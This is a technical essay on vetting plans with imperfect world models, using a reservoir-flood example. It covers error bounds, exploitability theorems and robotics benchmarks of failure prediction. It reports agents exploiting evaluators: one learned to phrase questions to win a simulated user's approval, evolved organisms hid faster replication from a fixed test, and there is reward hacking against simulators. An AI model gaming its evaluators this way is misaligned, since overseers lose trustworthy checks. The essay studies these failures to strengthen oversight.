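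Even a few attempts can weaken a check. In the earlier reservoir example, the simulation had to catch about 80% of harmful schedules for a pass to be worth acting on. A check that catches 90% on the first attempt blocks only 81% of harmful schedules that get two independent attempts and 73% of those that get three, so by the third attempt a pass is no longer worth acting on.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the planner changes one day's release by 1%, the model will probably make almost the same error as before, so the extra attempt adds little risk. Feedback can make an extra attempt riskier. If the operator says that the river came too close to the levee at one town, the planner may lower the predicted water level there by making the town safer, or by finding a pattern of releases for which the model underestimates that level.

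Most resubmissions are legitimate, since engineers improve plans by learning why they failed. The operator can allow them but should count them, along with any runs the planner made in the flood model before its first submission. Running one schedule several times with different random weather and reporting only the best result also counts as several attempts.

The operator can also keep a second flood model that nobody uses during revision, and run the final schedule through it once. If the schedule fails and the planner revises it in response, the second model has become part of the search. Oreskes and colleagues raised the same problem with hydrologists who keep adjusting a model until it fits the data they had held back.

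### Training on the verdicts

A planner that submits only one plan may have been trained on thousands of earlier verdicts. That training is itself a search for plans that pass vetting, even if the planner never had access to the vetting model.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a case of this in an AI agent trained to carry out tasks for a simulated user, played by another language model. When the simulated user responded with little randomness, the agent earned higher rewards and learned faster. But it did worse when other language models played the user, apparently because it had learned to phrase questions in ways that got favourable replies from that simulator. An agent trained with a more varied user coped better with the change.

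*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an older case, which shows that selection based only on a test's verdicts can find the test's errors without any planning. A researcher, Ofria, wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise, because the test always used the same inputs and the surviving organisms stopped replicating when they received them. When Ofria varied the inputs, organisms that used their faster method only some of the time could still pass by chance. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the main environment, which corresponds to monitoring a plan after approval.

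*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) offers some evidence against this worry. It describes a language model trained to write plans that a simulator then scored. The researchers later showed the model 441 pairs of plans, each with one that had scored and one that had not, and asked which the simulator would rate higher. The model couldn't reliably tell, and the researchers take this as a sign that it hadn't simply learned what the simulator rewarded. This is weak evidence, because a system can exploit a simulator without being able to predict its scores when asked. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent exploited its simulator even though it was a single layer of arithmetic that couldn't answer questions.

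Someone could also attack a vetting model deliberately, for example by tampering with its training data or with the observations it starts from.

### Shared data

A planner with no access to the flood model can still benefit from that model's errors if its own model has the same errors. Wang and colleagues warn that when one system both acts and evaluates, shared data and internal representations can make both functions fail together.

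In the levee example, suppose the planner picks the best of 1,000 schedules in its own model, and that model's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the flood model's. The flood model will then overrate the chosen schedule by half of 3.2, or about 1.6 standard deviations, on average. This is roughly as much as if the planner had picked the best of a dozen schedules in the flood model itself. The chance of a false pass rises from about 1 in 120 to roughly 1 in 5, even though the planner submitted only one schedule.

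This kind of overlap is easy to miss. Two river models from different companies may use the same rainfall records and valley map, and two language models may have learned from much of the same text. The operator can estimate the overlap by running both river models on past floods and checking whether they are wrong in the same places and in the same direction. If they are, a new survey or rainfall records that the planner's developers never used may improve the check more than a finer simulation would.

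## How far ahead an imperfect model can safely judge

Even a flood model that shares no errors with the planner becomes less reliable the further ahead it predicts, because each day's prediction starts from the one before. Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked out how quickly this happens, which depends mainly on how wrong the model can be in a single step and how many steps count.

### Measuring the error in one step

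The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Suppose the flood model gives tomorrow a 70% chance of a low river, 25% of a high river and 5% of a levee break, while the true chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. The chance that the river is high or a levee breaks is 30% in the model and 40% in reality. No event has a larger difference, so the distance is 0.1. Half the sum of the differences for the three outcomes (10, 5 and 5 percentage points) gives the same result.

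The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. One minus the distance, here 0.9, is their overlap. In the rest of this section, δ is the largest such distance over all states and actions, so it is the model's worst one-step error.

### The simulation lemma

In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) prove a simulation lemma: if every transition probability and reward in a model is close enough to the truth, any policy earns nearly the same expected total reward in the model as in reality. The proof sets aside paths that include a very rare transition, since these add little to the expected total. On the remaining paths, each step changes the ratio between a path's modelled and true probabilities by a factor close to 1, so the error stays small if the model is accurate enough for the length of the plan.

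Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the modern form. Let V be a plan's expected total in reality and V̂ its expected total in the model. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the model has the rewards right and the discount factor is γ, then

|V − V̂| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)².

With an effective horizon of h = 1/(1 − γ) steps, the right-hand side equals h(h − 1)δ, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the possible error. A longer plan has more steps at which the model can diverge from reality, and an early divergence leaves more steps to misjudge.

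At long horizons this bound becomes useless. With h = 100 and δ = 0.02 it allows an error of 198, although no plan can earn more than 100. The reason, Lobel and Parr explain, is that the standard proof adds a full new error at every step, even after the model and reality have almost nothing left in common. They track the overlap instead. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − δ of it, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. This leads to

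|V − V̂| ≤ h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ),

which gives 66 in the same example. No smaller bound holds for every model, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches this one exactly. On the river, it would be a town that stands forever in the model, while in reality its levee has a chance δ of failing each day and nobody rebuilds.

The overlap also gives a bound for a rule about the chance of disaster, with the same formula that Dalrymple and colleagues used. If the state records whether a town has flooded, the real chance of a flood within n days can exceed the simulated chance by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. For a δ of 1 in 1,000 and a year of daily steps, that is 31 percentage points. If the model puts the chance of a flood at zero, δ must be below about 1 in 180,000 to guarantee a real chance below 1 in 500 for the year. The possible error grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps rather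 than its square, because the rule counts a disaster once however early it comes.

### Errors that grow and errors that fade

Total variation distance doesn't reflect how far a wrong prediction is from the actual outcome. If the model predicts a level of exactly 3.01 metres and the river reaches 3.02, the distance is 1, the maximum, because the two outcomes don't overlap. For quantities such as water levels, it makes more sense to measure the size of the error.

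How fast the size grows depends on the Lipschitz constant L, the most by which one step can multiply a gap between two states. If each step adds a new error of at most e, the error after H steps is at most e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)). When L is above 1, this grows exponentially, as the textbook chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Suppose the flood model adds an error of 1 centimetre a day for 30 days:

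- With L = 0.9, the total stays below 10 centimetres.
- With L = 1, it can reach 30 centimetres.
- With L = 1.1, it can reach about 1.6 metres.

A river channel is like the 0.9 case because extra water drains away. A reservoir is closer to 1 because water missing from the model's count stays behind the dam until someone releases it.

A policy that reacts to the state can make errors grow faster, because a wrong level in the simulation then leads to a wrong release. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of the simulation lemma for smooth systems without randomness. It holds only if γL(1 + Lπ) is below 1, where Lπ measures how strongly the policy's actions respond to the state. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this means errors can grow by no more than about 1% a step for the lemma to apply. A fixed schedule has an Lπ of zero, so it is easier to simulate than a policy that responds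 to the gauges, but it is less able to cope with a surprise.

### Two plans in the wrong order

An operator choosing between plans may care more about their order than about their exact totals. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, exploitation therefore means a reversed ranking. Let J(π) be the expected total of policy π in reality and Ĵ(π) its total in the model. The model is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

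J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′).

This use of the word is broader than in the fireball and hide-and-seek cases, because the pair only has to exist, whether or not anyone searches for it.

Two kinds of model never put a pair of policies in the wrong order. A trivial model gives every policy the same total, and an equivalent model ranks every pair correctly. The paper's main theorem is that every other model reverses at least one pair, provided that the policies' real totals aren't all the same and that the set of policies contains an open subset. An open subset is a region in which a policy can change slightly in any direction and still belong to the set. For example, an operator might release water with a probability of 0.30 when the reservoir is high and 0.10 when it is low, and be free to adjust either number a little. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies, or to policies with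 very little randomness, doesn't rule out a reversal, because both sets contain open subsets.

The proof compares gradients:

1. Write a policy as a list of numbers giving the probability of each action in each state. The expected total is then a ratio of two polynomials in those numbers, so it changes smoothly as they change.
2. At any policy, the gradient points in the direction that raises the total fastest. Reality has one gradient and the model has another.
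3. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises the real total and lowers the simulated one. A small step along that change and a small step back give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order.
4. If the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset, the properties of these ratios extend the agreement to all policies. The simulated total then rises whenever the real one does, so the model is equivalent, which the theorem ruled out.

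A model can be right about whether each change helps on its own and still be wrong about whether two changes help when combined. Suppose each small unit added to the autumn release raises the real score by 3 points and each one added to the spring release raises it by 1, while the model predicts 2 and 1. The model correctly predicts that both increases help. But cutting the autumn release by one unit and raising the spring release by 2.5 units lowers the real score by 0.5 and raises the simulated score by 0.5.

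This result is less alarming than the paper's title. The theorem shows that a slightly wrong model cannot rank every possible plan correctly, but it provides no evidence about the particular plan under review. The steps in the proof can be arbitrarily small, so the two policies might differ by only a few cents of revenue. They might also be schedules that nobody would propose. Even a correct ranking can allow a false pass, as with the earlier flood model that halved all damage.

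### Choosing from a short list

Operators normally compare a few schedules, and a finite list contains no open subset. A finite list offers some protection against errors in the reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the order of two cleaning plans, though it ties some that the owner values differently. A score that counts only the attic can reverse the order, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

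Skalse and colleagues proved that a harmless simplified or altered reward of this kind exists for practically any finite list of plans. As the true reward gradually changes into its opposite, any two plans must tie before they can swap places, so the reward at the first tie has not yet reversed any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from this theorem, but it is easy to meet.

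No matching guarantee holds for errors in a model of how the world works. A plan's total reward is a weighted sum of the individual rewards, but it depends on the transition probabilities in a more complicated way, and those probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1. The paper's counterexample has three policies. One earns the full reward at every step wherever it ends up, another never earns anything, and the third always earns something in between. These three have the same order under every model, so no altered model gives a different but harmless ranking. This rules out a general guarantee, but it poses no danger in this case, since an operator with only these three plans could rank them correctly using any flood model. Whether some extra condition would restore the guarantee is an open question.

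The guarantee would be of limited use in vetting anyway, because it would show only that some harmless wrong model exists, and the operator needs to know whether the model in use is harmless. The simulation lemma is more helpful. If the model's estimate of each plan's total is off by at most B, two plans whose simulated totals differ by more than 2B must be in the right order. A plan that leads a short list by more than 2B therefore also has the highest true total, but a plan with a smaller lead may not.

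### A tolerance and a safe horizon

Since tiny reversals don't matter, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines exploitability with a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one scores more than ε higher in reality and the other scores more than ε higher in the model. A step's reward is at most 1, so a tolerance of 1 equals the most that a plan can earn in one step.

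Such a pair requires the model to be off by more than ε on at least one of the two policies. Setting the bound from Lobel and Parr equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

If the effective horizon is no longer than H, the model isn't ε-exploitable on any set of policies. With ε = 1 the formula shrinks to 1 + 1/√δ. These are the results in steps, rounded down:

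| Largest one-step error (δ) | Safe horizon with ε = 1 | Safe horizon with ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 37 |
| 0.001 | 32 | 105 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 321 |
| 0.000001 | 1,001 | 3,167 |

Cutting the model's error a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, extends the safe horizon only about ninefold when ε is 1. According to *ℓp Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014), the number of samples needed to learn a distribution grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so this reduction could require about 10,000 times as much data.

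Improving the model's accuracy extends the safe horizon further if the tolerated error grows with the length of the plan. An operator who accepts an error of 10% of the largest possible total, whatever the plan's length, gets a safe horizon of about 12 steps at a δ of 0.01 and about 1,100 at 0.0001. This tolerance might be reasonable for power revenue, but not for harm to a town, because a longer plan doesn't make greater harm acceptable.

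A model within its safe horizon can still rank the worse of two plans slightly higher. The definition counts a pair only if the simulated and real gaps both exceed ε, so the simulation might score one plan 0.1 higher when the other is really better by more than ε. The real loss in such a case can't exceed 2ε, and the operator should set the tolerance accordingly.

The formula can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose a dam has two gates. One is safe, and the other has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a permanent failure each day it is used, but the model mixes them up. With an effective horizon of 100 days, always using the safe gate is worth 100 and always using the risky one is worth about 91, and the model swaps these values. Its error for any single day is tiny, but the errors add up because the plan uses the same gate every day.

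Most models do better than the worst case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives two examples of exploitable models with three states and an effective horizon of 10. In one, δ was 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66, compared with a bound of 8.79. In the other, δ was lower, at 0.64, but the largest reversal was 4.35. One-step error alone is therefore a poor guide to how badly a particular model ranks plans. Singh (2026) found something similar in a small experiment in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, where the least accurate of three versions of a model was the best at long-range planning.

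### Where would δ come from?

The safe horizon is only as reliable as the value of δ, which covers every state and action, including opening all the gates in the middle of a drought. A large model error in that case shortens the safe horizon for every schedule, even those that never open all the gates in a drought. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the simulation lemma that instead uses the average error over the states and actions the plan passes through in the model. The operator can list these from the rollouts, and only needs to know how accurate the model is for them.

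But the new schedule takes the reservoirs to levels they have never had in October, so nobody can measure the error at those levels. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another version of the lemma, with an added term for how far the policy under evaluation departs from the one that produced the data. The guarantee therefore weakens as the new schedule moves further from the old one.

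Even perfectly relevant records would support only a short safe horizon. If a certain kind of levee failure never happened in thirty years, or about 11,000 days, its daily chance could still be as high as about 1 in 3,700 by the rule of three, and a model that leaves it out could have a δ that large. With ε = 1, the safe horizon is then about 61 days, even if the model is right about everything else. This estimate is optimistic because neighbouring days aren't independent.

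Kearns and Singh dealt with missing data by dividing the states into known and unknown. A state counts as known once the system has tried each action there often enough. Their model sends every path that leaves the known states to a single dead end with no reward, so apart from small estimation errors, wrong guesses about unfamiliar conditions can't inflate a plan's score. A vetting model could treat the dead end as a disaster. However, when the score is an average per step, the number of trials their proof requires for each state grows with the fourth power of the horizon, so a plan twice as long needs 16 times as many.

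### Looking less far ahead

Planners often compensate for a poor model by shortening the horizon. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes earlier work in which an intermediate horizon gave the best results, and the best horizon grew as the model received more data. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best planning horizon on four simulated control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four tasks was 9% to 86% worse than at the original setting of 6.

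This works for planners that replan after each action, but not for someone approving a year's schedule. The operator could always satisfy the safe-horizon formula by choosing a lower discount factor. The model would then rank schedules reliably, but by a score that ignores most of the year. With an effective horizon of 11 days, a flood 30 days away counts for only about 6% as much as the same flood today, and one 200 days away counts for practically nothing.

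### What counts as a step

Dividing a year into 52 weekly or 12 monthly steps instead of 365 daily ones barely extends the safe horizon. Suppose the daily δ is 0.0001 and the operator tolerates an error worth seven days' reward. The safe horizon is then about 269 days. If the operator chains seven daily predictions into one weekly step, the error per step can be seven times as large. With the same tolerance, now one week's reward, the safe horizon is about 39 weeks, or 272 days.

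Longer steps help if predicting a week directly produces smaller errors than chaining seven daily predictions. This can happen because a direct prediction doesn't build on mistakes in earlier ones. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted a false fact in a model's internal state. The false fact kept affecting later predictions when the model predicted step by step, but its effect faded when the model reasoned to the distant outcome without feeding back intermediate predictions. The direct method was also more accurate over long horizons.

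Planning experiments point the same way. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a coarse model set intermediate goals and a fine one worked out how to reach them. This raised the success rate for pushing a T-shaped block to a target position from 84% to 89% when the target was 25 steps away, and from 17% to 61% when it was 75 steps away. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) reports an average relative improvement of 200% on long tasks from models that predict many steps at once. But these are planning results, and coarse steps also make the search easier, so better predictions may not account for all of the gain.

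Coarse steps also introduce errors. Luo and Li (2026), in *Escaping the One-Step Trap*, trained 319 models and found that long steps helped only if the skills the planner used as steps could reach the right intermediate goals. With random skills, every model failed completely on two of the four tasks. They also studied skills that might either succeed quickly or wander until time ran out. A model that predicted the average duration regardless of where the skill ended made errors up to 23.5 times as large as those of a model that accounted for the endpoint. A weekly flood model could make a similar mistake by combining a storm's usual duration with its usual damage, when long storms do most of the damage. Longer steps also provide fewer examples to learn from, since the 11,000 days in the river's records make only 360 months.

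The 2026 survey *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists several remedies for accumulating errors and concludes that "none eliminates the problem". Frequent observation of the real river comes closest, so Ammann's design, which checks the next two days' releases each day, requires much less accuracy from the model than approving a year's releases at once. With a δ of 1 in 1,000, the model's probabilities can be off by at most 0.2 percentage points over two days, compared with 31 over a year.

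The length of an approval can also vary over the year. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) varied the planning horizon from state to state, looking further ahead where the model's accumulated error was small. On the river, that might mean approving two months of releases in a dry summer but only a few days at a time once the winter storms begin.

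## How well learned world models predict failure

The error bounds above describe the worst case. For learned world models in robotics, researchers can measure the actual error, because a robot can attempt a task in the model and then on a real table, where a failed attempt rarely does serious damage. Several of these models rank robot policies well, but they are much worse at predicting which attempts will fail, and a vetting rule depends on those predictions.

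### Ranking policies in a video model

In the most favourable large study, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings. The resulting world model takes the first images from a robot's four cameras and a sequence of arm positions, and generates what the cameras would show next. A policy acts inside the generated video for eight seconds, and a person watching the video marks it as a success or a failure.

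The team compared these results with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot, using eight policies and five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. In familiar scenes, the model ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones, though they were too low. Underestimating success is less dangerous for vetting than overestimating it, but a rule requiring 80% success in simulation would have rejected some policies that succeed 80% of the time in reality.

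Choromanski and colleagues also tested unfamiliar scenes. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy as a distraction, or a new object for the robot to pick up, then built the same scenes physically. For the strongest policy, the model predicted that toys would reduce performance least, the cloth more and the new object most, which was largely right. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but this comes from one policy and a handful of conditions. The videos also helped explain some failures. In one video, the policy reached for a banana when instructed to pick up a pink brush it had never seen.

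The safety tests come closest to plan vetting. The team generated scenes in which nobody could tell from the picture and instruction alone whether the robot would behave safely. Told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand while reaching for it. Told to close a laptop, it shut the lid without removing a pair of scissors. The team then set up these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. They report no matching test of scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely, so the experiment confirms some of the unsafe behaviour the model predicted but does not estimate how much it misses.

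The paper lists other limits. The model has trouble simulating contact between the gripper and small objects, and in one video an object appeared out of nowhere. It could not yet keep video from several cameras consistent for a minute or more. People also had to score every video, which would be slow for thousands of rollouts.

### The same movements for two minutes

A policy acting inside a generated video may move differently from how it would in reality, which makes the two runs hard to compare. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *WorldOracle*. They recorded real robots and human hands at work, gave world models the opening images and the recorded movements, and compared the predicted video with the recording. The tasks were picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each recording lasted about two minutes and contained several attempts,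 about 40% of which failed. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the predicted gripper picks it up.

At the end of each attempt, an AI judge checked statements about the real outcome, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper", against the predicted image. These are the average percentages of statements that the predictions got right for one two-armed robot:

| World model | First 30 seconds | Full recording |
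|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73% | 60% |
| IRASim | 56% | 42% |
| DreamDojo | 53% | 38% |
| Cosmos 3 | 53% | 33% |
| Ctrl-World | 51% | 38% |

Over the full recording, even the best model got about 40% of the statements wrong. The score penalizes invented successes and invented failures equally, so it doesn't measure the rate of false passes. In at least one test, outcomes didn't become harder to predict over the full recording. For human hands, a model called JointControlVideo scored 55% over the first 30 seconds and 56% over the full recording.

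All the models followed the arm or hand much better than the object it was handling. On a 100-point measure of position, Cosmos 3 scored 89 for the robot's arm and 45 for the object, and IRASim scored 79 and 29. In one case, the predicted arm closely followed the real one, but a drawer that had closed in reality stayed open in the video. This gap makes sense because the model receives the arm's movements as input but has to predict what the drawer does. A flood model likewise receives the releases as input, so a simulation that shows them accurately may still be wrong about the levee.

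### How, where and when policies fail

A world model can predict a policy's success rate correctly and still be wrong about why the policy fails. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models for this error in *WorldFailBench*. Their main tests compare the models with RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator that stands in for reality. They ran five policies 50 times on each of 20 tasks, in the simulator and the world models. Because chance affects every run, they then ran the simulator a second time and compared its two sets of results to show how well even a perfect model could do.

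For each task, they calculated the correlation across the five policies between the model's results and the simulator's, then averaged over tasks. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of results lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship:

| | Success rate | Stage at which policies fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, second run | 0.942 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 |
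| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 |

With only five policies, the correlation for any one task must be noisy. But the second run of the simulator also used five policies and still reached 0.942, so noise can't explain most of the gap.

The models could barely predict how policies differ in the stage at which they fail. In a task where a robot arranges blocks by size, a policy called FastWAM failed at grasping the smallest block in 66% of the simulator's runs and at placing a block in 16%. DreamDojo predicted 6% and 46%, so an engineer who relied on it would try to improve placing instead of grasping. A flood model with the same flaw would predict the right number of floods but in the wrong town, and the river's operator would strengthen the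 wrong levee.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes that make a policy fail. They varied the position, angle or size of an object in small steps until they found neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They fixed a list of 60 such pairs, measured the success rates again with new runs, and had each world model run the same policy ten times in each condition. In 400 of the 420 comparisons, the model understated the effect of the change.

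In the clearest case, the robot had to adjust a bottle. When the bottle's angle changed from −60° to −80°, the success rate in the simulator fell from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted that the rate would rise, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

The 400 out of 420 is less striking than it looks. The comparisons overlap because all seven models were tested on the same 60 pairs. The researchers also chose the pairs for their large changes, which leaves an imperfect model much more room to understate a change than to overstate it. No model could have overstated the fall from 100% to 0%. The results on direction are better evidence. They measure, in effect, how often a model correctly identified the worse of two neighbouring conditions. The best model for each kind of change did so 69% of the time for position, 59% for angle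 and 76% for size, with ties counted as errors. The simulator's second run was right 95% to 100% of the time.

Vetting a plan often depends on finding the point where it becomes unsafe. A reservoir operator may already know that 85% full is safe in October and 100% is not, and need the model to show where between them the danger begins. If the model smooths out an abrupt change in risk, the operator could approve an unsafe schedule.

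In a second simulator, LIBERO, several predictions instead overestimated failure. Three policies failed to grasp a can of soup in 18% to 36% of runs, but DreamDojo predicted failure at that stage in 98% to 100%. When a book's angle changed by 10°, success fell from 100% to 70%, but three models predicted 0% success at both angles. A model that predicts failure for every plan can't help anyone choose among them, even though it never passes a bad one.

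The benchmark also includes two tasks on a real humanoid robot, sweeping up trash and collecting clothes. The model A2World predicted how policies differed in their types of failure fairly well for sweeping (correlation 0.51) but not for clothes (−0.21). Zhang and colleagues had no second set of real runs for comparison, and each task had only four policies, so chance may account for part of the drop. Even so, an operator shouldn't assume that a model validated on one task will be reliable on another.

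### Why a model may expect success

Robot recordings mostly show people demonstrating how to do a task properly. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspected that models trained on these recordings learn to expect success whatever the robot does, which they call optimism bias. *MiraBench* tests this by altering movements that had succeeded so that the robot should fail, for example by weakening its grip or making it let go too early, and then checking whether the predicted video still shows a success.

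Across 12 model versions, the share of failures that the videos preserved ranged from 13% to 87%. After further training on successful demonstrations by one type of humanoid robot, the smaller version of DreamDojo completed ordinary tasks in 92% of its videos, up from 14%, but the share of failures it preserved fell from 49% to 23%. A developer who tested it only on ordinary tasks would have missed this decline. The larger version preserved only 13% of failures both before and after the same training.

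These scores may mislead because Yang and colleagues inferred from basic physics that the altered movements would fail, without running them. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, ran movements with the same kinds of alterations in a simulator, and 1,196 of 1,680 still succeeded. They included mild alterations, so the failure rate in MiraBench may well be higher, but some of the models' apparent optimism could be correct prediction. The high score of Wan 2.1, which preserved 87% of failures, may also mislead, because its videos in a pilot study were so implausible that a success might have been hard to recognise.

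Xu and colleagues give a simple argument for why records of success can leave a model insensitive to actions:

1. Suppose that in the training data, each situation x always appears with the same action, π(x).
2. Take any model f(x, a) that predicts the outcome from the situation and the action.
3. Define a second model, h(x) = f(x, π(x)), which looks only at the situation.
4. The two models make the same prediction for every example in the data, so training on those examples gives no reason to prefer the one that takes account of the action.

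The argument shows that a perfect fit to the data is no evidence that a model takes actions into account. It doesn't prove that a real model will ignore them, since the model may learn about them from similar situations. Suppose the river's operator has always emptied the reservoirs before a storm, and the towns have always stayed dry. "The towns stay dry in storms" fits this record as well as "the towns stay dry in storms if the operator empties the reservoirs first". Only a schedule that doesn't empty the reservoirs first would show the difference, and that is the kind of schedule the operator is using the model to evaluate.

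### Teaching a model to recognise failure

If the bias comes from missing failures in the training data, adding some should reduce it. Xu and colleagues altered successful movements by varying amounts, ran them, and trained existing world models on both the resulting failures and successes. They then tested predictions for 30 failed attempts by a real robot arm to move a cup. A model with extra training on successes alone made predictions that looked more like success in 27 cases, compared with 10 when the training also included failures.

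Those counts come from an automatic comparison of images, which seems to exaggerate the problem. Three people judged predictions for 15 of the failures. They saw success in 8 predictions from a model trained only on successes, compared with 13 by the automatic measure, and in none from the model trained on failures, compared with 6.

A model can also become less optimistic without getting any better at telling success from failure. In a set of simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues counted how often a model gave an attempt a low score, meaning 0.5 or less on a scale where 1 is best:

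| | Failed attempts with a low score | Successful attempts with a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on the standard data | 20% | 31% |
| Extra training that included altered attempts | 70% | 38% |

If the reservoir operator refused every schedule with a low score, and reservoir schedules behaved like these attempts, using the first model would be worse than not screening at all, because it refuses a larger share of good plans than of bad ones. If 1 in 100 schedules is harmful to begin with, about 1 in 87 of those that pass would be harmful. With the second model, the figure would be about 1 in 200, which is a large improvement but still far from the 1 in 500 at which approval was worthwhile.

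The same training didn't help on a different set of tasks. The model gave a low score to about 97% of failed attempts, but also to 99% of successful ones. The first figure would look excellent alone, so anyone who tests a vetting model has to report both.

The kind of failure in the training data also mattered. A model trained on altered demonstrations separated success from failure much better than one trained on the same number of failures from a policy's ordinary runs. This may be because an altered demonstration matches a successful one until it goes wrong, so the model can learn which movement made the difference. But the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, so the reason is uncertain. Training on failures with a cup didn't clearly help with picking up cubes.

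Another team got a similar benefit from this kind of training. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that earlier models generated successful endings for failed grasps, and that training on altered actions cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The predictions were compared with results from a simulator, not a real robot.

### Why the studies disagree

The highest correlation comes from a world model that also learns how attempts fail. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared the model's predictions for six policies with 90 real sessions per policy, and found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates. The best model in WorldFailBench reached 0.597.

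Training on failures may explain some of the difference, but the first test was also easier because the model received the movements that each policy had made in the real session. The policy chose those movements while watching what really happened, so they can contain hints about the outcome. For example, a robot that has missed a cup will often reach for it again. In WorldFailBench, as in the Google DeepMind study, the policy reacted to the model's images, so early errors in them could change the policy's later movements. A model that vets a plan nobody has carried out can't get hints from the real outcome.

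The studies also average their results differently. A single success rate per policy combines many scenes, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Zhang and colleagues calculated correlations separately for each task, where fewer errors cancel, and deliberately tested conditions close to failure. Choromanski and colleagues used eight-second tasks and a large commercial video model, whereas several models in WorldFailBench were much smaller. A stronger video model might do considerably better on WorldFailBench, although MiraBench results suggest that size alone won't be enough.

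These differences reconcile the favourable and unfavourable results, because ranking policies takes less accuracy than approving a single plan. The direction of the error also varies: Veo's predictions were too pessimistic, while those of most models in MiraBench were too optimistic. An operator therefore can't apply a standard correction and would have to run real tests to measure the bias for the particular model and task.

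### Agents with an accurate simulator

An AI agent can also make poor use of accurate predictions. Qian and colleagues gave agents an exact simulator of games and robot tasks, and the agents that used it most didn't benefit most. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in over 99% of tasks, and its success rate fell from 35% without the simulator to 27% with it. GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks, and its overall success rate rose only from 47% to 48%, although its success rate in a game about crossing a frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%.

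Requiring agents to simulate lowered average performance further. Agents often simulated and replanned repeatedly without making progress, and those that made more simulator calls succeeded less often. Agents probably make more calls when a task is hard, so this correlation doesn't show that extra calls do harm.

Qian and colleagues found that when an agent used a video model to help answer questions about images, the simulations could make it more confident in a wrong guess. The agent would ask the video model to illustrate its guess, and the video could look convincing even when the guess was wrong. They suggest simulating several competing guesses and comparing each with what the agent can observe. Similarly, a human reviewer who asks a model to show how a schedule keeps the towns dry may get a persuasive picture of dry towns even if the schedule is flawed. The reviewer should also ask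 the model for the most likely way the schedule could fail.

### Checking a simulated failure

When a simulation shows a plan failing, people can investigate that specific failure. The Google DeepMind team could put real scissors on a real laptop to check a predicted failure. If the flood model shows water cutting off a hospital, a surveyor can measure the height of the road. The prediction may turn out to be the model's error, but checking it takes a day's work.

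An investigator can learn much less from a simulated success. The plan may be safe, or the model may have wrongly predicted a good outcome, as it did when it showed the gripper picking up fruit. Wang and colleagues write that "an inaccurate future can make an unsafe action appear acceptable". Ruling out such an error directly would require carrying out the plan, which vetting was meant to avoid.

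A mediocre world model can be quite good at finding plans that need a closer look but poor at showing that the rest are safe. Suppose 1 in 100 plans is harmful, and a simulation flags half of the harmful plans and 5% of the harmless ones. A flagged plan then has about a 9% chance of being harmful, up from 1%, which easily justifies an inspection. A plan that passes still has about a 0.5% chance of being harmful.

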